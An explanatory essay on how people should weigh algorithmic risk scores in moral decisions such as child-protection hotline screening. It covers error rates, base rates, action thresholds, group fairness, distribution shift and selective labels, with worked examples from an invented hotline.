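# Weighing an Algorithm's Advice in Moral Decisions: Error Rates, Training Data and the Particular Case

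## Which decisions are these, and what does the machine contribute?

Algorithmic decision support gives a person a computer's assessment of a case but leaves the decision to that person. One of its best-documented uses is in child protection. A teacher, nurse or relative reports to a hotline that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The worker who takes the call looks the family up in official records and sees a score that summarises the risk. The worker must then decide whether to "screen in" the report, which agencies call a referral, by sending an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the referral by closing it without an investigation.

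Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has run its hotline this way since August 2016. Its software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, computes a score from 1 to 20. The worker also has the caller's account and hundreds of items of administrative data on the children and adults involved, including past welfare contacts and criminal history, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Workers struggle to use so much material systematically on every call, and the score condenses it. The county cannot investigate everyone. The hotline records 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and an investigation burdens a family even when it turns up nothing. Regulations require an investigation for calls about bodily injury or sexual abuse, and the worker decides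 which of the other calls to investigate.

Judges, doctors and hospital committees all face decisions in which a mistake in either direction could badly hurt someone, and they have to choose before anyone knows the outcome. A judge setting bail may have a computed estimate of the chance that the defendant will reoffend. A doctor deciding whether to continue treating a patient who cannot speak may have a statistical forecast of recovery. A transplant programme has more patients than kidneys, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use this example to work out how AI could improve moral judgment in medicine.

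### How likely is harm, and how likely is too likely?

The hotline worker has to judge how likely it is that a child in this family will come to serious harm, which is a factual question, and what risk of harm justifies intruding on a family, which is a moral one. Suppose two workers agree on every fact about the family and both put the chance of harm at one in ten. One sends an investigator because leaving a child in danger seems far worse than an unwelcome visit. The other has seen what investigations do to families and closes the referral, wanting better grounds for one. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) named this distinction in the subtitle of *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge: Separating Truth from Justice*.

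A factual disagreement and a moral one can look alike from outside. A judge who releases many defendants may be lenient, or may be poor at telling who is dangerous. Researchers have often assumed one of these explanations away. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), which concerns doctors prescribing for urinary tract infections, notes that a prominent analysis of bail treated all judges as equally skilled and attributed the variation in their decisions to leniency, while a study of caesarean sections treated all doctors as having the same preferences and let only their skill vary. The paper's own framework lets both vary. A machine's good predictions can make up for a person's poor skill at predicting, but they don't address leniency, which may not be a fault.

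To get from a probability to an action, someone needs an action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that setting it requires a value for each of four possible outcomes. On the hotline, the worker either investigates a family or leaves it alone, and a child in that family either is or is not in danger. People who most fear missing a child in danger will set a lower threshold than people who think needless investigations are very bad. So, as *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues, accurate predictions do not make the decisions based on them neutral.

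Philosophers of science discussed this problem long before risk scores existed. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence good enough given how serious a mistake would be. Researchers in social work draw a similar distinction. *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems* uses a standard model of child-protection decisions that separates the level of concern about a child from the threshold for acting on it. In the model, that threshold depends on the worker's views, knowledge and experience rather than on an objective measure.

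### What the score estimates

The machine usually contributes an estimate that answers a narrow version of the factual question. Allegheny's tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the referral (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Its developers built the model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 items of data available at the time of each call. The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again. The developers dropped that outcome from later versions because including it meant that a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

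Court-ordered removal is a more serious event than a second phone call, but it is still a stand-in for harm. A child can be harmed without a court learning of it, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's public page on the software, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". A worker who takes that description literally will treat the score as a prediction of harm, although the model was trained to predict removal.

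Even an extreme score doesn't settle the moral question of whether to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examine a similar tool used in Douglas County, Colorado. At the time of their study, a child with the highest score, 20, had a 35 percent chance of being placed outside the home within two years. For scores below 9, the chance was under 5 percent. Most people would probably think a 35 percent chance is enough to send an investigator, since a visit is much milder than a removal. The model provides no basis for deciding whether 5 percent is enough. The workers had the percentages on their screens, but in transcripts covering 207 referrals, the researchers never saw them settle on a level of risk above which they would investigate.

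Newer systems can read text such as case notes, which hold narrative detail that tools running on database records miss. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) used a language model to score 583 families from 37,201 case notes at a child welfare agency in Toronto. The question put to the model was still factual, but "risk" meant departure from the agency's goals for its work with the family, which is even further from harm to a child.

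Moral judgments do enter through the design. In Allegheny, when the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the household is under 16, the software shows the worker the label "high-risk protocol" and selects investigation by default. When the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to close the referral. Someone at the county chose these cutoffs, and so gave a general answer to the moral question before any particular call came in. The same would hold in a court that ran on scores alone. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) observes that even automatic use of a prediction presupposes a rule, such as a level of risk below which defendants go free.

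Such rules tend to get less attention than the predictions they use. In 1975, medical researchers worked out how to find the best threshold for treating a patient when the probabilities are known and so is how the patient values the outcomes. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) searched the later literature and found that people who set thresholds in practice have generally not built on that result.

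### Automation, manual decision and cooperation

An agency can divide the work between person and machine in three ways. Under full automation, a rule turns the machine's output directly into an action. For example, an investigator is sent out whenever the score passes a cut-off, without anyone having considered the call. In a fully manual decision, the worker has the call and the records but no score. In human-machine cooperation, a person decides after weighing the machine's recommendation.

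Allegheny's hotline was fully manual until August 2016. In its 2024 review, the department graded referrals from those years by the scores the tool would have given them. By that measure, workers had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These figures show how far the workers departed from the model, and are only indirect evidence of how often they were wrong.

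An agency's description of its arrangement may not match how its workers make decisions. Regehr, Enosh and Bosk (2021), in *An Ecological Model for High-Risk Professional Decision-Making in Mental Health*, describe two American states that used the same tool for assessing the risk of child maltreatment. One state required the risk score to determine the next step, and most workers there said they often had to take actions they strongly disagreed with. The other state asked only that the score inform the decision, and few workers there made any meaningful use of it. The first state had something close to full automation even though it employed caseworkers, while workers in the second in effect decided manually. For a person and a tool to cooperate, the person has to weigh the score as well as be present.

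In theory, people and machines usually make these decisions together. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, attribute this to legal, safety and moral reasons for leaving the final decision to a human, and they ask whether the practice makes sense where human behaviour is known to be unreliable. The question is fair, because there is a long dispute over whether people or statistical formulas predict better, and evidence that people advised by a machine often do worse than one would hope.

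The model's mistakes alone can't settle whether an agency should use it. In their ethical analysis in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill stress that every predictive model will label some endangered children low-risk and some safe ones high-risk, wherever the agency sets the cut-off. But the agency made these decisions before it had the model and would still make them without it, so the ethical question is how the model compares with the alternative. A wrongly flagged family may suffer stigma as well as an investigation, and that counts against the model only to the extent that the alternative would have spared more families or protected more children.

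### The terms, and an invented hotline

A recommendation is the machine's output for one case, whether a score, a classification or a proposed action. Allegheny's software produces all three, as a number, a risk label and a default choice. An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. Overrides were common there between December 2016 and November 2018, when staff followed the default to investigate in 61 percent of the referrals that carried it, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

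A worker may override the algorithm's score without distrusting it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the score is one factor alongside the agency's resources, any recent investigation of the family and what the caller said. A worker may think the risk estimate is wrong, or may accept it but see no use in an investigation because a colleague visited the family last week. Both decisions appear in the record as the same override.

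The training sample is the set of past cases the machine learned from, such as the 77,000 referrals in Allegheny. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the population a case comes from. For a hotline, that population is the families people call about, and serious harm may be much more common among them than among families in general.

A machine that flags harmful cases can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, so sensitivity and the false negative rate add up to one.

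From here on, the example is a fictional hotline, whose numbers are invented and do not describe Allegheny County or any other agency. The hotline receives 1,000 referrals, of which 100 involve serious harm to a child, so the base rate is 10 percent. Its machine either flags a referral or does not, without giving a score. It flags 80 percent of the harmful referrals (the sensitivity) and misses the other 20 percent (the false negative rate). It also flags 15 percent of the referrals that do not involve serious harm (the false positive rate). The example assumes that the truth about every referral is known, so that the errors can be counted. No real agency knows this, because much of what happens in families that nobody visits never comes to light.

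When one of the flagged referrals reaches a worker, the worker has to weigh the flag in making a decision about one family. The worker may know the machine's error rates and something about the cases it was trained on, and has also just spent ten minutes on the phone hearing information that the machine never received.

Obeying the flag takes a moment, while ignoring it leaves the worker with the same job as before the machine arrived. Weighing it properly seems to require doing that whole job and also working out how far to believe the machine. If so, the arrangement that agencies most often choose is also the one that requires the most work from their staff.

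## What does a known error rate say about the case at hand?

The worker at the invented hotline can turn the machine's error rates into a probability for one family by counting referrals. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the machine flags 80 of the 100 referrals that involve harm. With a false positive rate of 15 percent, it wrongly flags 135 of the other 900.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
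|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 flagged families, 80 are cases of serious harm, which gives a positive predictive value of 37 percent. Of the 785 families without a flag, 20 are cases of serious harm, or 2.5 percent. Before the machine ran, the worker's best guess for any family was the base rate of 10 percent, so a flag nearly quadruples the probability and the absence of a flag cuts it by about three quarters. Neither figure takes into account what the worker heard on the phone, and both hold only if new families resemble those used to measure the error rates.

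### Why "80 percent sensitive" does not mean "80 percent likely"

The machine's sensitivity is 80 percent because it flags 80 of the 100 harmful cases. Its positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged case is harmful, is only about 37 percent, because those 80 are among 215 flagged cases. Someone who hears the first figure can easily mistake it for the second. The second is lower because harmless referrals to the hotline outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces 135 false flags.

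The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For the hotline, that is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.135), or 37 percent again.

The base rate can matter more than anything about the machine. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid tests for Covid-19. The test catches 80 percent of infections and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy people. When 5 people in 10,000 have the virus, a positive result is right 2 percent of the time. When 1,000 in 10,000 have it, a positive result is right 81.6 percent of the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard figures for breast cancer screening.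 If the test catches 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy women, and 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, about 7 percent of those who test positive have the disease.

Professional training does not reliably prevent this mistake. According to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, medical students and professionals often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine. Between 65 and 93 percent of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. On a score that also counted how confident people were in their answers, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, but that comparison was between groups of only 19 and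 11 people.

Counting whole cases, as in the table above, makes the problem easier. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomised trial with 329 medical and psychology students, in which 36.2 percent found the right predictive value when given the figures as counts, compared with 21.6 percent when given them as odds. Even with counts, nearly two in three got the wrong answer. An agency would probably do better to print "37 in 100 flagged families" beside the flag than to give its staff the error rates and leave them to work out the figure.

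### One accuracy figure can hide both kinds of error

Suppliers often describe a machine by its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. Out of 1,000 referrals, the hotline's machine correctly classifies 80 harmful ones and 765 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 84.5 percent. A machine that never flagged anybody would miss every child in danger, but its accuracy would be 90 percent because it would be right about all 900 harmless referrals.

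Even two useful machines can have the same accuracy but differ in how many harmful cases they miss. A second machine that caught only 50 of the 100 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 105 harmless families would make 155 mistakes, as many as the hotline's machine. But it would miss 50 endangered children, while the hotline's machine misses 20.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that, for this reason, whoever runs such a system should have to publish its rates of both kinds of error for each group. For example, wrongly refusing food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't. They also point out that a system with an overall error rate of 10 percent can be 97 percent accurate for one group and 65 percent accurate for another. This would be the case if the second group made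 up a little over a fifth of the cases.

### From a probability to an action

Whether 37 percent is enough to send an investigator depends on the action threshold, which follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Call the probability of serious harm p. Investigating is a mistake only if the family is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. Closing the referral is a mistake only if a child is in danger, so its expected cost is p times the cost of a false negative. Investigating has the lower expected cost when:

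p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The formula covers four possible outcomes with only two terms because each term is the difference in value between two outcomes. The term for a false negative is how much worse it is to leave an endangered child alone than to send someone. The term for a false positive is how much worse it is to investigate a harmless family than to leave it alone. *The threshold model revisited* presents the original medical version this way, with separate values for treating and not treating patients with and without the disease.

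Suppose the agency judges a missed case of serious harm to be five times as bad as a needless investigation. The threshold for investigating is then a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 16.7 percent. The 37 percent risk for a flagged family is well above that threshold, while the risk for an unflagged family is only 2.5 percent. A worker who knew nothing else would investigate the flagged families and close the other referrals. Without the machine, the same worker would put every family's risk at 10 percent and close every referral.

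The agency can also compare whole policies by weighting each error by the harm it does. If a needless investigation counts as 1 and a miss as 5, following the machine leads to a total weighted harm of 135 + 100 = 235. The total is 500 for closing every case, 900 for investigating every case, and 355 for following the rival machine, which has the same accuracy.

The number five is a moral judgment that no error rate can supply. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) studied how groups of postgraduate students, most of them medically qualified, made judgments of this kind. Each group listed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, then divided 100 points among them. One scenario asked when to move an HIV patient to a more expensive second-line treatment without a test to confirm that the first had failed. A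 group that met in person set the threshold at 24 percent, which means they thought wrongly waiting was about three times as bad as wrongly switching. A group that met online set it at 46 percent for the same scenario, then at 42 percent when they repeated the exercise.

The threshold also depended on how the question was asked. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups settled on thresholds of roughly 50 percent when they weighed the harms explicitly. When some of the students made decisions about individual patients described on paper, their choices implied a threshold of 36 percent.

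Criminal justice shows a similar spread. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Put into the formula, those ratios give thresholds of 28 percent and about 6 percent. In criminal trials, the traditional view is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Cofone and Strandburg cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. Read as a ratio of harms, the maxim requires a probability of guilt above 91 percent.

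When nobody has stated a ratio, the formula can be used backwards to work it out from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, an agency that investigates when the risk of serious harm is 5 percent or more is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a needless visit.

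The agency may not need a precise ratio. At the invented hotline, anyone who thinks a miss is between about 1.7 and 38 times as bad as a needless investigation will decide to investigate the flagged families and close the other cases. The exact ratio starts to matter when something else the worker knows moves a family's probability close to the threshold.

### Calibration, and accuracy on similar cases

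Most real tools give each case a score instead of only flagging it or not. If the score is a probability and the tool is well calibrated, the worker can compare the score directly with the threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration to mean that, for example, among the people to whom the tool assigns a probability of 30 percent, about 30 percent turn out to have the outcome. If the true share is 15 percent, a worker with a threshold of 16.7 percent will investigate all of those families when the better decision is to close their referrals.

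A tool can be calibrated without being informative. A tool that assigned a 10 percent risk to every family reported to the hotline would be perfectly calibrated, because 10 percent of them do involve serious harm, but it wouldn't help in choosing between them. A score that is calibrated across all cases can also be wrong for a recognisable type of case, because overestimates for one type can cancel out underestimates for another.

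The same is true of the hotline's 37 percent, which is an average over 215 quite different families. Suppose 115 of the flags are for families the agency has investigated before, and 66 of those are right. The other 100 are for families new to the agency, and 14 of those are right. The average is still 80 in 215. But the chance of serious harm is 57 percent for a flagged family the agency has investigated before and 14 percent for a flagged new family, which is below the threshold of 16.7 percent. A worker who knows only the average will send investigators to all 100 new families, but one who knows the 14 percent figure will want some further reason first.

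The narrower figure is the better guide if it is based on enough past cases. But every family is unique in some respect, so an agency that keeps adding conditions (new to the agency, one parent, a child under two, a call from a neighbour) will soon be calculating percentages from a handful of families. There is no formula for where to stop, so someone has to judge which similarities are likely to affect the machine's errors and how many cases make a percentage worth trusting.

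### Why error rates differ between groups

Error rates often differ between groups of people as well as between types of case, and this has caused the best-known dispute about risk scores. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as black defendants to have been labeled low-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of people given it in each group went on to reoffend.

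Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together, using an equation that links the quantities in the hotline's table:

false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value) × sensitivity

If a tool has the same positive predictive value for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate and sensitivity cannot both be the same for the two groups. In the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years, so any tool whose high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups would have had a different false positive rate, a different sensitivity, or both.

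For example, suppose the hotline's 1,000 referrals come equally from two districts, and that 60 of Northside's 500 referrals involve serious harm, compared with 40 of Southside's. In each district, the machine catches 80 percent of the harmful cases, and a flagged case has a 37 percent chance of involving serious harm. To produce these figures, the machine must wrongly flag 81 of Northside's 440 harmless families and 54 of Southside's 460, which are false positive rates of 18 percent and 12 percent. A harmless family in Northside is therefore about one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged, although a worker has no reason to treat a flag differently in the two districts.

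The agency could require a false positive rate of 15 percent in both districts. The machine would then wrongly flag 66 families in Northside and 69 in Southside, but a flag would no longer indicate the same chance of serious harm in each district. Serious harm would be present in 42 percent of flagged families in Northside and 32 percent in Southside. To interpret a flag accurately, a worker would have to take the family's district into account.

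Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting all three approximately requires being close to one of those cases. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the exceptions to Chouldechova's result as equal base rates or a tool that makes no false positives.

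The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any way of assigning risk, including a panel of experienced people, so going back to human judgment would not avoid the problem. But the theorem doesn't justify every gap between groups. A tool may do worse on one group because its makers had poor data on that group, and better data could fix that. The theorem concerns the gap that would remain. It also takes the base rates as given, but an agency's records may overstate one group's risk.

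Calibration within the family's group is more useful to a worker deciding about one family, because it lets the worker take the score at face value. False positive rates matter more to the families and to whoever is accountable for how the burden of needless investigations is distributed. An agency that decides to even out that burden must also choose which groups to compare. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, notes that equal error rates between two racial groups overall do not guarantee equal rates among, for instance, defendants with similar criminal records.

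### What people do with the figures

An agency that has good figures must still choose which ones to show its staff. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several options on 272 American adults. Each participant read a table of facts about a person in California, such as age, education and weekly hours of work, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants completed ten practice rounds and then 40 that counted towards a cash bonus, and they learned after every answer whether it was right.

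A control group worked alone. Four other groups saw a machine's predictions, which were right in 32 of the 40 cases. One saw only the predictions. Another also learned at the start that the machine was right 80 percent of the time. A third saw the machine's confidence in each prediction. The last saw both the overall figure of 80 percent and how often the machine had been right about similar people. The researchers worked out the second figure by training another model on the first one's mistakes.

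| What participants saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No machine | 0.780 |
| Prediction only | 0.790 |
| Prediction and "80 percent accurate" | 0.796 |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 0.825 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 0.815 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, getting about 33 of 40 answers right compared with about 31. Participants who were told the machine's overall accuracy followed it more often than those who saw only its predictions, but they did not score significantly better than people working alone. This is what one would expect if an average gives people a reason to trust the machine more in general but doesn't help them tell when to trust it.

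Information about individual cases could also mislead participants. Behzad and colleagues chose the machine's eight wrong predictions so that its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both misleadingly high in half of them and suitably low in the other half. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants who saw either measure were less likely to follow the wrong predictions when the measures were low, and more likely to follow them when the measures were high. When the measures were high, seeing the machine's confidence nearly tripled the odds of following a wrong prediction, and seeing its accuracy on similar people nearly doubled them.

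Members of the same team later presented the experiment to doctors in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which describes accuracy on similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The experiment's published results do not support that claim. In those cases, showing people the accuracy figure made them more likely to be wrong, though perhaps slightly less so than showing them the confidence figure. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

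There is also evidence that showing probabilities doesn't always help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working alone got only 24.6 percent of the answers right. Seeing a machine's predictions raised that to between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and adding the predicted probabilities brought no significant further gain. When the machine was wrong, people who saw the probabilities gave the right answer 37.5 percent of the time, the highest share of any group, but they agreed with it only 75.8 percent of the time when it was right.

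An agency can state the same error rate in more than one way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people played clinicians looking for an invented disease. They made each diagnosis by judging whether a picture of tissue showed more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, all of which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

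In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 percent were correct, and gave a third no figure. (They had rounded the true error rate of 16.7 percent to 20 percent.) On the samples that the AI always got wrong, students told "20 percent wrong" made errors 13 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent among those told "80 percent correct" and 29 percent among those given no figure.

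The groups ranked in the order one might predict, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The "20 percent wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. The "80 percent correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the others. So the experiment is some evidence that warning people about errors works better than giving no figure, and much weaker evidence that "20 percent wrong" works better than "80 percent correct".

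When the researchers asked participants afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, the group given no figure answered most accurately, 22 percent on average, although it had followed the bad advice most often. Its members had a fair idea of the overall rate, but that rate was perhaps of little use here, because the AI was wrong about every sample of one kind and right about all the others. No group was told this.

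The second experiment replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made errors on about 17 percent of the samples where the AI was wrong while it was advising them, significantly fewer than the 30 percent among those who did not read it. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that worked without the AI. The warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. People who had read it made errors on 32 percent of the samples where the AI was wrong, and people who had not read it made errors on 35 percent. Those who worked without the AI made errors on 4 percent of the same samples.

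The warning may have done more good once the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read it then made errors on 15 percent of the critical samples, not significantly more than the 6 percent among people who had never had the AI's help. People who had used the AI without a warning made errors on 24 percent, significantly more than the unaided group, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant. Unlike workers at a real hotline, the participants needed little help. They could do the task almost perfectly alone, so the AI had much more room to mislead them than to improve their accuracy.

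## How far does the error rate hold outside the training data?

Suppose the agency that runs the invented hotline takes over a second district, where 3 percent of referrals involve serious harm instead of 10 percent. It uses the same machine there, and the error rates stay the same. Of 2,000 referrals, 60 involve serious harm, and the machine flags 48 of them. It also flags 15 percent of the other 1,940, which is 291 families. Of the 339 flagged families, 48, or 14 percent, are therefore cases of serious harm.

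In the first district, a flag meant a 37 percent chance of serious harm, above the agency's threshold of 16.7 percent. In the new district it means a 14 percent chance, so a worker who knows nothing else should close the referral. If a miss still counts as 5 and a needless investigation as 1, the total weighted harm is 291 + 60 = 351 from following the flags and 300 from closing every referral. The same flag therefore supports opposite decisions in the two districts, and the decision changes when the base rate of serious harm falls below about 3.6 percent.

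Anyone who knows the new base rate can make this correction, but it is harder to know whether the error rates have stayed the same. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical researchers, explains that places where an outcome is more or less common may also differ in their mix of cases. For example, harmful cases in the new district might be milder and harder to recognise, in which case the machine would catch fewer than 80 percent of them.

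### Other places and later years

Moving the machine to a new district is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build or test a machine and the cases it is now used on. Researchers look for the effects of such shifts through external validation, which means testing a finished model on new people, usually from another place or a later period.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1 percent of patients died and the model's average estimate was 5.6 percent. By the end, only 2.8 percent died, but the average estimate had risen to 7.6 percent. The model still ranked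 patients by risk about as well as before. A hospital could therefore still use it to pick out the patients who needed the closest watching, but a patient who refused surgery because of a 7.6 percent estimate might have been badly misled.

*Validation of prediction models* reports a similar pattern among people hospitalized with heart failure. The effect of each risk factor hardly varied between hospitals or periods, but the underlying risk of death varied substantially. In cases like these, an agency can correct much of the error by re-estimating the probabilities from its own recent records.

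Sometimes the ranking fails too. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gets 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays and had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients who were similar in age, pain and other such respects, and whose X-rays were taken on similar scanners and ordered with similar urgency, the AUC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently relied heavily on facts about patients and hospital routine, which could be quite different in another hospital.

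Using a model can also change the population. If investigators protect many of the children in flagged families, later records will show less harm among those families, and the flags will look less accurate than they were. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is permanently validated, and they recommend testing a model locally before an organisation adopts it and checking it regularly afterwards.

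### Too few similar cases

An error rate based on few cases can mislead even when the population has not changed. In the first district, 14 of 100 flagged families new to the agency turned out to involve serious harm. The 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in the sample, runs from 8.5 to 22 percent and includes the threshold of 16.7 percent. If the agency had found harm in 140 of 1,000 such families, the interval would run from 12 to 16.3 percent, with its upper end just below the threshold.

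A worker who has to decide today should still use 14 percent, because it is the best estimate available, but the agency should not build a rule on it yet. Van Calster and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. In the new district, where 3 percent of referrals involve serious harm, the agency would need about 3,300 to 6,700 referrals to collect that many.

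### Outcomes that nobody saw

An agency often learns the outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. Only if a judge releases a defendant does anyone find out whether the defendant would appear for trial or commit another crime while free. Similarly, when a hotline closes a referral, nobody visits the family.

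According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such records estimates how likely the outcome is only among people for whom a human already thought it likely.

Suppose the invented agency, like a real one, discovers harm only when it investigates. It receives 200 referrals about parents with a recent drug conviction. In 50 of them, the caller said something that alarmed the workers, who sent an investigator, and the investigator found serious harm in 20 cases. The workers closed the other 150 referrals, and serious harm went undiscovered in four of those. The true rate of serious harm is therefore 24 in 200, or 12 percent, but the rate among investigated families is 20 in 50, or 40 percent. A machine trained on the records of investigated families, which include the conviction but not what the caller said, will estimate the risk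 at about 40 percent for all parents with a recent drug conviction.

The agency can't correct the figure, because it doesn't know about the four children. As far as it knows, anywhere from none to all of the 150 closed referrals involved harm, so the true rate could be anything from 10 to 85 percent. Narrowing that range requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming, roughly, that people with the same recorded facts had the same risk whichever way the decision went. That assumption fails if a judge noticed something important that wasn't in the file, and the paper can then generally give only a range.

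*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* tested the effect in simulations of a hotline. The researchers hid the outcomes of closed referrals while training their models, then tested the models on all referrals. Every model that learned from outcomes did worse than when it was trained on complete records. A real agency can't run this test, and error rates measured only on the families it investigated may look lower than they are.

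*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists ways that researchers commonly handle missing outcomes. One is to fill them in from the observed outcomes, which works only if closed cases resemble investigated ones. Another is to predict a different outcome that is recorded for everyone.

### Stand-ins for what matters

Allegheny's tool predicts court-ordered removal as a stand-in for harm to a child. Similarly, courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show who was arrested. Suppose 30 percent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime within two years. If police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a fifth in the second, the re-arrest rates will be 15 percent and 6 percent. A model that predicts re-arrest accurately will rate people from the first neighbourhood two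 and a half times as risky, although they offend no more often. Testing the model on next year's arrests would not expose the mistake, because those records would have the same fault.

Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the software on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. The software raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

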